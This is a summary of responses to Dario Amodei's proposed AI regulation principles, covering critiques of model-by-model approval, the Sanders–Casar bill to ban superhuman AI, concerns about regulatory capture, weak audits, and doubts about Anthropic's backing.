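Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that regulating models one at a time will fail because nobody can reliably determine how dangerous a model could become. Companies could then continue dangerous work with an official "stamp of approval". Voluntary classes have the same weakness, but a government's approval would probably reassure people more, so a mistake could do more harm. A regulator could reduce the problem by placing the burden of proof on the developer and refusing permission when tests are inconclusive, but this would amount to a ban if good tests were never developed.

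A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would permanently outlaw AI that surpasses human intellectual capabilities and pause advanced development until comprehensive federal rules are in place. Officials would not have to decide which advanced models are safe enough, but they would still need a test for when a model had surpassed people. Amodei rejects a pause partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first.

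Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objects that Amodei gives officials too much power. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that he argues the regulator would be a single point of failure, and that rules only large companies can afford to follow would let those companies write them and shut out rivals. Exempting smaller companies partly answers this, because a start-up far from the frontier would face none of the duties, but it would face all of them as soon as it became a serious competitor. An appeals process and published reasons for each decision would limit an official's power to favour one company.

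thezvi supports much of the plan but doubts that risk assessments and audits would have enough force. A company determined to get around the rules could write a report that met every formal requirement and revealed little. Embedded evaluators might notice what the report left out, provided the company gave them the access it had promised.

Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, agrees with many of the principles but doubts that Anthropic will support them. He says the only federal bill the company has backed was an industry draft from October, which would have overridden certain state laws and let the government block models only when they posed imminent catastrophic harm. Amodei has since promised to make passing his principles one of his top priorities. Bullock suggests writing a strong bill that contains them and seeing whether Anthropic endorses it.
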